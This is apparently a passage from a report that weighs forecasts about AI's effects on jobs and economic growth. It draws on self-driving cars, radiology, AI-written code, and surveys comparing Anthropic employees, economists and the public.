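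Their evidence for this includes the history of computers. A modern chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to owners of computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that people spend less of their income on it while using far more. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, according to a summary of a related paper by Jones on the blog Conversable Economist (2026). If all software became free and unlimited, the formula above gives a gain of about 2% (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02).

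Jones also calculates that output would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which is about half of the inputs to the economy. The formula for the software team would give a doubling if half the work took no time. The difference shows how much these estimates depend on assumptions about how well one input can replace another.

Jones and Tonetti also argue that the gains from automation come slowly even when managers aren't cautious. A firm switches a task from people to machines when the machine becomes slightly cheaper, so it saves almost nothing at first. The gains grow afterwards because the machine keeps improving faster than people do. They estimate that if the United States had automated no further tasks after 1950, its total factor productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023. This estimate is shaky because they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks had been automated in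 each year, a step they call "heroic".

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern and growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and growth explodes, but not until around 2060, after machines have taken over the last weak links.

Others expect weak links to hold back growth for less time. In the fastest scenario Jones considers, growth reaches 13% by 2040, but Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to come earlier and growth to reach at least 30%. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation moves fast enough. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the two groups' disagreement mainly to weak links. The dispute is mostly about how fast s will rise. With s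 at 30% the ceiling is 1.43, but at 90% it is 10 and at 99% it is 100. People who assume that AI can already do the whole job will expect change too soon, but those who assume that s will stay at today's level will fail to anticipate later change.

### Why automating tasks need not remove jobs

The weak-link idea also applies to quality. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the qualities of the steps multiply. Ten steps that each go right 99% of the time produce a good result about 90% of the time, while ten steps at 90% do so only about 35% of the time. If nine steps are perfect and the tenth works half the time, the whole process works half the time.

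*O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, applies this model to a worker whose job is partly automated. For example, a consultant has eight hours to divide between analysing data and talking to the client. The quality of each task is the hours spent on it divided by ten, and the project's value is the two qualities multiplied together. Four hours on each gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If AI does the analysis at the same quality, the consultant can spend all eight hours with the client, and the value doubles to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the AI's analysis were only half as good as the consultant's, the project would still be worth as much as before. Automating one task also changes how much a firm gains from automating the others, so the most profitable choice can be to automate several at once or none. Some firms may therefore do nothing for years and then change a great deal.

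A job is usually a bundle of tasks, as the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs*. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* gives the example of radiologists, who read scans but also check patients' histories and sign off on reports. Which tasks remain also affects pay. If AI takes over the part that needed an expert, more people can do the job, so employment may rise while wages fall. David Autor and Neil Thompson have found that automation replaces expertise in some jobs and adds to it in others, as Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group.

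Cheaper output can also raise demand. If a tool cuts the labour needed for each unit by a third, employment stays level only if customers buy 50% more. Tawil thinks this is plausible in healthcare and education but doubts that firms would go to court twice as often if lawyers cost half as much. In farming, people didn't eat enough extra food to keep farm workers employed.

Economists often cite bank tellers as an example, and Oks gives the figures. A cash machine transaction cost a bank 27 cents, compared with $1.07 at the counter. The number of cash machines per million Americans grew from 31 in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000, and the average branch went from 21 tellers to about 13. But branches became cheaper to run and new laws let banks open more of them, so the number of urban branches rose by more than 40% between 1988 and 2004. Tellers per branch fell by more than a third over the same years,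 so the total number of tellers stayed roughly the same. Tellers also spent more time selling loans and credit cards. Without the change in the law, banks might well have ended up with fewer tellers.

The number of full-time tellers later fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. Oks attributes this mainly to smartphones, because customers who could bank on a phone no longer needed a branch or the tasks that cash machines had left to people. A weak link can protect jobs for decades, but only while the process still needs that step. A prediction in 1977 that machines would halve the number of tellers would have come true about 45 years later, mainly because of smartphones rather than cash machines.

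### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a well-known case of people mistaking a demonstration for a finished product. In 2005, five vehicles drove themselves around a 132-mile desert course in a race run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Google started its own project in 2009, and by the end of 2010 its cars had completed ten 100-mile routes on Californian roads without the safety driver having to take over. After watching a car do the task, several people in the industry predicted when the next developments would come.

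| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Situation when it came due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Selected families near Phoenix rode with an employee at the wheel |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels for ride services | 2021 | No such cars in service; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
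| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, 2016 | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | 2021 | People drove nearly all Lyft cars |
| Waymo, Google's former project, 2018 | Up to 20,000 new Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | A few hundred cars |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | None; Tesla began a small service in 2025 with an employee in each car |

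These famous forecasts came from people with cars or shares to sell, and some insiders were more cautious. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said in 2016 that the cars might arrive in three years or thirty, depending on the place and the weather. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive anywhere in all conditions.

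Rare situations caused most of the delay for self-driving cars. Urmson often showed a video of a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road with a broom. A car that meets one new situation every few thousand miles will look perfect on a test drive and still be unsafe as a taxi. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. American investigators found that Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

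Proving that a car is safe also takes many miles. In the United States, about 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. At the human rate, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−1.09n/100,000,000), which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Developers can shorten the wait by also using less serious crashes as evidence, but a test drive is still too short to show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

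Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, a decade after Google's cars drove their hundred-mile routes. Arizona had allowed driverless cars with few conditions, whereas California required permits from two agencies. Waymo began carrying its own employees around San Francisco without a driver in March 2022, but could not charge the public for driverless rides until August 2023. The permit requirements therefore delayed paid service there by at most about 17 months, and Waymo would have spent some of that time testing anyway.

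A company can also lose permission to operate. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles by then, but California suspended the company's permits three weeks later over that one failure and how Cruise handled it. Its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year.

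By September 2026 Waymo was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's breakdown of its fleet adds up to at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them around San Francisco and Los Angeles (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In California alone the cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day, but they drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Even allowing for rides in other states, that is far short of the million trips a day that Waymo described in 2018. In October the company opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*), and then added nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly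 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

The delay has two parts. In the first, from 2010 to 2020, self-driving cars could not do the whole job without a person ready to take over, so firms had no finished product to adopt. This is why Brin's forecast failed, though it was off by only about three years.

The years since 2020 are better evidence of how long a finished product takes to spread. In 2020 Waymo had a car that could work without a driver, in a state that allowed it, and six years later it had a few thousand of them. Zimmer and Musk would probably have missed their dates by years even if the cars had been ready when they spoke, because buying cars and opening city after city takes time. Some of the delay still came from the cars' limited capability, since Waymo did not take the public onto motorways until late 2025 and had to prepare the cars for each new city. When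 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road to wait for remote staff to confirm what to do.

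## Have people close to a new technology overpredicted its effect on jobs?

Self-driving cars weren't ready by the predicted dates, and once they were ready they took years to spread. Other famous forecasts about machines and jobs also need to be checked for both whether the machine could do the work by the predicted date and whether the work had changed by then.

| Forecaster and date | Closeness to the technology | Forecast | Deadline | Did the capability arrive in time? | Did the work change in time? |
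|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Wrote some of the first AI programs | Machines able to do any human work | 1985 | No | No, and Simon expected people to keep jobs |
| Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, 2004 | Economists | Driving in traffic will stay with people | None | Yes, against their forecast: driverless taxis by 2020 | Hardly, as they expected |
| Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, 2013 | An economist and a machine-learning researcher | 47% of American jobs at high risk | About 2023 to 2033 | For some of the jobs | Little by 2023; the later date is still open |
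| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Pioneer of the method, also worked at Google | AI better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | For some single findings | No, the number of radiologists rose |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | Head of Anthropic | AI writing 90% of code | June to September 2025 | On some teams at Anthropic | About half of Anthropic's code, less elsewhere |
| Managers in a McKinsey survey, 2025 | Work at firms that use AI | 32% expected AI to cut their firm's headcount | Mid-2026 | Not part of the forecast | 14% reported cuts |

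Herbert Simon knew AI as closely as anyone in 1965, having helped write a program that proved theorems in logic a decade earlier. In *The Shape of Automation* he predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a person could do. They weren't. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which came true only in 1997. But Simon didn't expect jobs to vanish. He thought people would keep the work where their advantage over machines was greatest, such as handling rough surroundings and serving other people face to face. He badly overpredicted the technology but was fairly sober about employment, almost the reverse of the mistake people attribute to insiders.

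Frey and Osborne's 47% comes from their 2013 paper, *The Future of Employment*. With machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on descriptions of their tasks. They then trained a statistical model on nine features of those occupations, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion each needed, and used it to estimate the chance that computers could do each of 702 occupations. Occupations with a chance above 70% employed 47% of American workers. Frey and Osborne wrote that these occupations could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two". They also wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear, a caveat that many people left out when they repeated the number.

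Later estimates were lower. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks individual workers reported, rather than at whole occupations, and put the American share at 9%. But this was also a forecast, and only employment data can test either one. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD compared jobs in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, using a newer measure of automation risk based on Frey and Osborne's approach. Employment grew by about 6% in the occupations most at risk and 18% in those least at risk. The high-risk occupations grew more slowly, as the measure implied, but few of their jobs disappeared.

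Employment fell in some occupations that Frey and Osborne rated likely to be automated and rose in others. They gave telemarketers a 99% chance of automation, and the number of American telemarketers fell by more than half between 2013 and 2023. They gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance, but the number of people in those jobs rose by about a quarter. Total American payrolls grew by some 20 million people over the decade.

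### Radiologists

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is probably the most quoted of all. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said that people "should stop training radiologists now" because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. According to The New Republic, he also said "It might be 10 years", but people who quote the forecast usually omit that part. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that neither of the other two AI pioneers on stage objected. Gans also found the argument compelling at the time.

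Gans now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the reading of scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the advice also depended on how many scans doctors would order, what the law would allow and what other work radiologists do. American radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so someone who started in 2017 would qualify in about 2022 and might work into the 2050s. Even if AI had matched radiologists at reading scans in 2021, that alone would not have justified the advice.

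Radiology models quickly did well on tests. CheXNet, released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to a CNN article reprinted by GRASP Lab as *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

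But most of these models are built for one question about one kind of image, while a radiologist has to look for everything at once. The physician Robert Wachter describes a demonstration in which an AI system detected a break in one forearm bone but missed a break an inch away in the other, because its makers had not trained it on that bone. He adds in *Premature Autopsy* that hospitals often have to buy each tool separately. Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's scans.

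General-purpose models can process any image, but in 2025 they were well behind radiologists. On *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a set of 50 difficult cases, radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best AI model, GPT-5, 30%. The cases were chosen to be hard and newer models have come out since, so these scores are weak evidence of how well AI reads routine scans today.

Breast screening is where AI has come closest to what Hinton described. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, an AI system read each mammogram first, and a second radiologist looked only at the suspicious ones. Wachter reports that radiologists in the AI group found 20% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. The history of computer-aided detection is a reason for caution, though, because radiologists adopted it quickly and it turned out to lack the capability its trials had suggested. The FDA approved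 it for mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven that had adopted it ordered 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers.

Hinton was therefore wrong about 2021 and at best partly right about 2026, even if he meant only the reading of scans. He told Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that he had meant only scan reading but had spoken too broadly, and that he was wrong on timing but not direction. He has also said he was off by about a factor of three, according to a talk summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. That would turn five years into fifteen and move the date to about 2031.

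The number of active radiologists in the United States instead grew by about 10% in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic, whose radiology department has a 40-person AI team, increased its number of radiologists by 55%, to more than 400. Average pay reached $520,000, according to Works in Progress, and $571,000 in a later survey. The first figure is 48% higher than in 2015, but prices rose by about a third over the period, so the real gain was closer to 10%.

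Hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, nearly 10% more than in 2022, and filled 97.6% of them, according to RT Medical's *Match Day 2026*. For a while, though, students seem to have taken Hinton's advice, and if so, his forecast helped to cause the shortage that now makes it look wrong. In 2020, graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of the places, which Wachter attributes to students deciding that the career was too risky. The number choosing the field had nearly doubled by 2024, but applications have fallen 14% from their 2023 peak.

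O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cite a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco area. Technologists operate the scanners rather than read the scans, so their shortage is a sign of how many scans doctors order and isn't evidence for or against what Hinton said about reading them.

### Why radiologists kept their jobs

The first reason is that the tools could not read most scans alone. They also don't always save time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its alerts are false.

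The second reason is that insurers and regulators restrict how the software can be used. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself, because one faulty program could harm many patients. The FDA also requires a new approval when a company retrains its model.

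Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. Researchers who followed radiologists in three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. By the formula for weak links, even instant reading would let such a radiologist do at most 1.56 times as much work. One reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the researchers had counted meals, teaching and hands-on procedures in the working day. That's a fair point, and the limit would be higher for a radiologist who mostly reads scans.

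Demand for imaging grew as well. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans. Doctors got results sooner and ordered more imaging. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. The average radiologist's caseload grew by another 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing.

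*Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues against drawing wider lessons from radiology. It describes a random sample of ten radiology AI products, none of which a patient could legally use without a clinician. Only one had its own billing code, so hospitals could charge nothing extra for using the others. Training places also limit the number of radiologists, so a fall in demand would lower their pay before it reduced their numbers. Translators and illustrators have none of these protections. Radiology is therefore weak evidence that other jobs are safe, though it is still evidence against what Hinton said about radiologists. That evidence may weaken, because new practices built around AI now claim large gains in efficiency, according to WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026).

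### Code

Amodei's forecast about code is easier to score because its deadline was only months away. In a March 2025 interview, he said that in "three to six months" we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that within a year AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it. Both forecasts, the first firm and the second hedged, were about who writes code, not whether programmers would lose their jobs.

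About seven months later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". The most careful check is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting single-use scripts would bring the company's share closer to 90%.

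Redwood interpreted "three to six months" as a roughly 65% chance that Amodei's forecast would come true within six months. Well-calibrated 65% forecasts still fail about one time in three, so this one miss is weak evidence of bias. Redwood's post was more critical of Amodei for not admitting afterwards that the forecast had not come true.

Redwood guessed that reaching the 90% mark would take 9 to 15 months. In January 2026, ten months after the forecast, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's spokesperson gave a lower figure of 70% to 90%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. If the top of that range is right, Anthropic reached 90% about four months later than Amodei had predicted.

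His forecast was much less accurate for the rest of the industry. Google put the AI-written share of its code at more than 25% in late 2024, and Microsoft put its own at 20% to 30% in April 2025, according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*. Researchers writing in *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions by American programmers on GitHub, and fewer in other countries. These figures all predate the deadline, so they don't show exactly how far off he was, but they would have had to triple within months for the forecast to hold across the industry.

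The share of code that AI writes does not measure how much the work itself changed. Redwood guessed that engineers on a team where AI writes 90% of the code are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Cherny's team now hires more generalists. Job openings for entry-level programmers have fallen, but Nolan cautions that AI may not be the cause. Amodei joked that people thought the forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

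At Davos in January 2026 he made a bolder forecast, that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The twelve months end in January 2027. This forecast should be a better test than the first because it covers the whole job, not just writing code.

### What firms expected of themselves

People who aren't insiders also expect too much. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey of people at firms that use AI. In the summer of 2025, 32% of 1,753 respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. In May and June 2026, 14% of 1,521 respondents reported that it had.

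Most of the people in the second survey had not answered the first, but the pattern was the same among the 552 who answered both. The second survey came a few weeks before the year was up, which is too short a time to explain much of the gap. Respondents also overpredicted increases in headcount. In 2025, 13% expected AI to increase their headcount, but only 8% reported an increase. So they expected too much change in both directions, and two-thirds reported little or none.

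These people do not build AI, and most aren't early adopters either, since nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents now work somewhere that uses it regularly. They were forecasting for their own employers, whose budgets, rules and old computer systems they presumably knew. They still overpredicted, which makes it harder to blame the error on watching a new model up close. They may have mistaken a plan for a forecast. The error doesn't seem to have made respondents more cautious, since 39% now expect cuts in the coming year.

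### Forecasts that were too slow

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard for computers. They could hardly imagine anyone writing down the rules a driver follows. Six years later, Google's cars were driving themselves around California. Levy and Murnane had assumed programmers would have to write the rules by hand, and machine learning mostly removed that need. They were wrong about what computers could do, but more Americans drove heavy trucks for a living in 2023 than in 2004.

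AI researchers have often predicted progress too late as well. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 of them when AI would reach various milestones. Their median forecast for writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade was about 2026, but ChatGPT could do it by around the start of 2023. Their median forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics competition, was about 2050, but AI systems had passed that mark by 2026. However, they also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, which was too early. Their forecasts were too late for work with words and symbols and too early for manual work, so they weren't consistently biased towards predicting fast progress.

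In December 2025, even Hinton said that AI had progressed faster than he expected since he left Google in 2023 (Fortune, 2025). He also predicted that AI would gain "the capabilities to replace many, many jobs" during 2026, this time limiting his forecast to capability.

### What scored collections can show

A list of failures, such as the website Boys Who Cried AI, can't show how often insiders are right. The site's entry on Hinton also confuses a prediction about capability with one about jobs. It quotes his claim that deep learning would do better than radiologists, then counts the claim as wrong because the number of radiologists grew.

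In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright asked a panel to judge the list. The panel found that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Kahn and Wiener weren't specialists in most of these fields, so their record doesn't show whether being close to a technology helps or hurts. It does mean that a forecaster's accuracy depends heavily on the field.

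The roboticist Rodney Brooks spent decades at MIT and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to check them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic", though he said many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

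Brooks mostly predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he is right if it happens late or never. Only one of the 18 predictions about cars that he lists in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* also includes a year by which the event will have happened.

Brooks also grades his own predictions. He said that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo seems to have offered one years earlier, but Brooks still counts such predictions as accurate because Waymo's remote staff can tell a car what to do. A stricter grader would call that one too pessimistic. Brooks does admit that he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he wrote his predictions and 582 times eight years later.

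Still, Brooks has worked in AI for 50 years and was far more cautious than most commentators. Some insiders in the self-driving industry were cautious too. Unlike many AI researchers, Brooks has experience getting machines to customers, and one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* argues that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change each run at their own speed, and that forecasters go wrong when they treat progress in one as progress in another. Brooks estimates that software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that a technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. If he is right, working in research could make people expect change too soon, while working on deployment makes them more patient. But Brooks may just be a cautious person, so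 his record alone can't settle this.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same dated questions to specialists in a technology and to "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other forecasting questions. When the institute scored the short-term questions in 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. The specialists had given an 8.6% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters had given 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

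The people closer to AI did a little better there, and the mistake was to expect too little progress. But that question was about capability, where we would expect specialists to have an advantage. Nobody seems to have run and scored a similar tournament on jobs, with insiders and outsiders predicting when the same changes in employment would happen, so the case that closeness leads people to overpredict changes in work rests mainly on individual forecasts like Hinton's and Amodei's.

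## Do people who build or use AI expect faster change than others do?

Hinton's and Amodei's forecasts became famous because they were bold, so they are a poor guide to what most people in AI expect. In two recent surveys, researchers asked people inside and outside the industry the same questions. In one, Anthropic's employees expected much faster change than the American public did. In the other, economists and people who work on AI gave almost identical forecasts for economic growth up to 2030. When two groups disagree about 2030, we can't yet tell whether either is wrong.

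### What Anthropic's employees expect

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared how 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults answered mostly the same questions. The employees came from every department and answered an internal poll between 9 and 12 August 2026, according to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the adults between 11 and 23 August and weighted their answers to match the population by age, sex, race, education, region and income. It used an opt-in online panel, so the sample leaves out adults who don't use the internet. Half of the adults gave forecasts for 2027 and half for 2030, while all the employees gave them for 2030. The adults could also answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out.

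| Question | American adults | Anthropic employees |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of it | 75% of it |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | More than half |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less (for the public, only those who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
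| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do, so they differ mainly about how quickly it will improve. Their answers were very far apart on the question about a Nobel-level discovery. That question concerned only whether AI could match a skilled expert, whether or not anyone used it for that, so the gap reflects beliefs about capability rather than use.

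Answers to the question about people's own work are harder to compare because the two groups do different jobs. Most people at an AI company work at a computer, while American workers also include nurses, drivers and builders. An Anthropic employee who expects AI to cover 75% of their work and a nurse who expects 28% could both be right. The employee would be wrong only if they assumed that hospitals will change as much as Anthropic does.

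The difference matters a great deal for output, though. Under the weak-links formula, a worker can become at most 1.4 times as productive if AI instantly does 28% of the work, and at most four times as productive if it does 75%.

The 17.1% growth figure was calculated from employees' answers, and no employee forecast it directly. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into the economic model from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) to calculate the growth that would follow. The answers covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and how easily workers who lose their jobs will find new ones. Beliefs about time savings explained the largest part of the gap between the two groups.

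Much of the predicted growth seems to come from the model. When Karger and colleagues asked another sample of Americans directly, in the survey described below, the median forecast was 2.4% a year for 2025–29, less than half the 5.4% that the model produced for 2030 from the public's answers. The samples and periods differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. People may not realise how much growth their beliefs about AI imply, or the model may overstate it. We don't know what growth rate Anthropic's employees would give if asked directly.

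The employees' answers to an internal poll are weak evidence that insiders believe what they say in public, rather than exaggerating to promote their companies. The median employee's answers imply growth of 17.1% a year, which is faster than the 10–15% or so that Amodei, the chief executive, has said AI could produce. The evidence is weak mainly because the 17.1% depends on the model used to derive it.

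Among both employees and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* that the groups seem to have similar theories of the labour market but different experiences of what AI can do. That is plausible, but the link could also arise because people who are generally gloomy, or who tend to pick high numbers, would give high answers to both questions in either group. The two groups could also share the same mistake. Bank tellers kept their jobs for decades after machines took over much of their work, so people who expect unemployment to rise because AI can do their tasks may be overlooking something.

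According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at the company were working about six hours for every hour an employee worked by August 2026. Individual employees produced more as they adopted new tools. But reading became a bottleneck, because even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

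People in such a workplace might naturally expect fast change elsewhere. But people who already expected fast progress were also more likely to apply for a job at an AI company. A single survey can't separate the effect of seeing new models early from that of who chooses to work there. To do that, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they joined.

### What economists and AI professionals expect

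*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 people who work on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey. They forecast the American economy first as they expected it to turn out, then under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and estimated how likely each scenario was.

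In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

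For 2025–29, the median overall forecast was growth of 2.5% a year among economists, AI professionals (industry and policy staff combined) and superforecasters, and 2.4% among the public. The American economy grew by about 2.4% a year between 2021 and 2025. The group medians ranged from 2.0% to 2.3% in the slow scenario, 2.6% to 3.0% in the moderate one and 3.3% to 3.7% in the rapid one. The groups differed more about 2045–49:

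| Group | Average chance given to the rapid scenario | Growth overall | Growth if progress is slow | Growth if moderate | Growth if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 16% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

AI professionals were hardly more likely than economists to expect rapid progress, but they expected more growth from the same AI. This is the closest we have to a direct comparison of how the two groups think a given AI capability will affect the economy. AI professionals' forecasts varied widely, and the middle half ranged from 3.1% to 10% in the rapid scenario. But a shorter version of the survey, given to a larger panel in February 2026, produced similar results. The median growth forecast under rapid progress was 6.0% among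 126 AI professionals and 4.0% among 54 economists.

The two groups agreed much more about work. Karger and colleagues asked about the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Economists expected 61.0% in 2030 and AI professionals 61.1%. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists expected 55% in 2050 and AI professionals 54%. In the larger panel, AI professionals expected 52%, three points lower than economists. So AI professionals expected AI to raise output more than economists did, but expected only slightly more people to leave the workforce.

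These figures are weak evidence about insiders in particular, because the main results combine the 27 industry respondents with policy researchers at think tanks and similar organisations. The survey team sent about 2,200 invitations to people at AI companies, some of whom may have received more than one, and 30 people finished the survey. People willing to spend a working day on economic forecasts may think more like economists than their colleagues do.

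Economists expected AI to improve substantially by 2030 but have little effect on growth by then. They most often attributed the small effect to slow and uneven diffusion, citing electrification, cars and personal computers. Their forecasts therefore rely partly on the same history as this report's second section, and will be too low if AI spreads much faster than those technologies did. The researchers expect to be able to judge later whose forecasts were most accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's project summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

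### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

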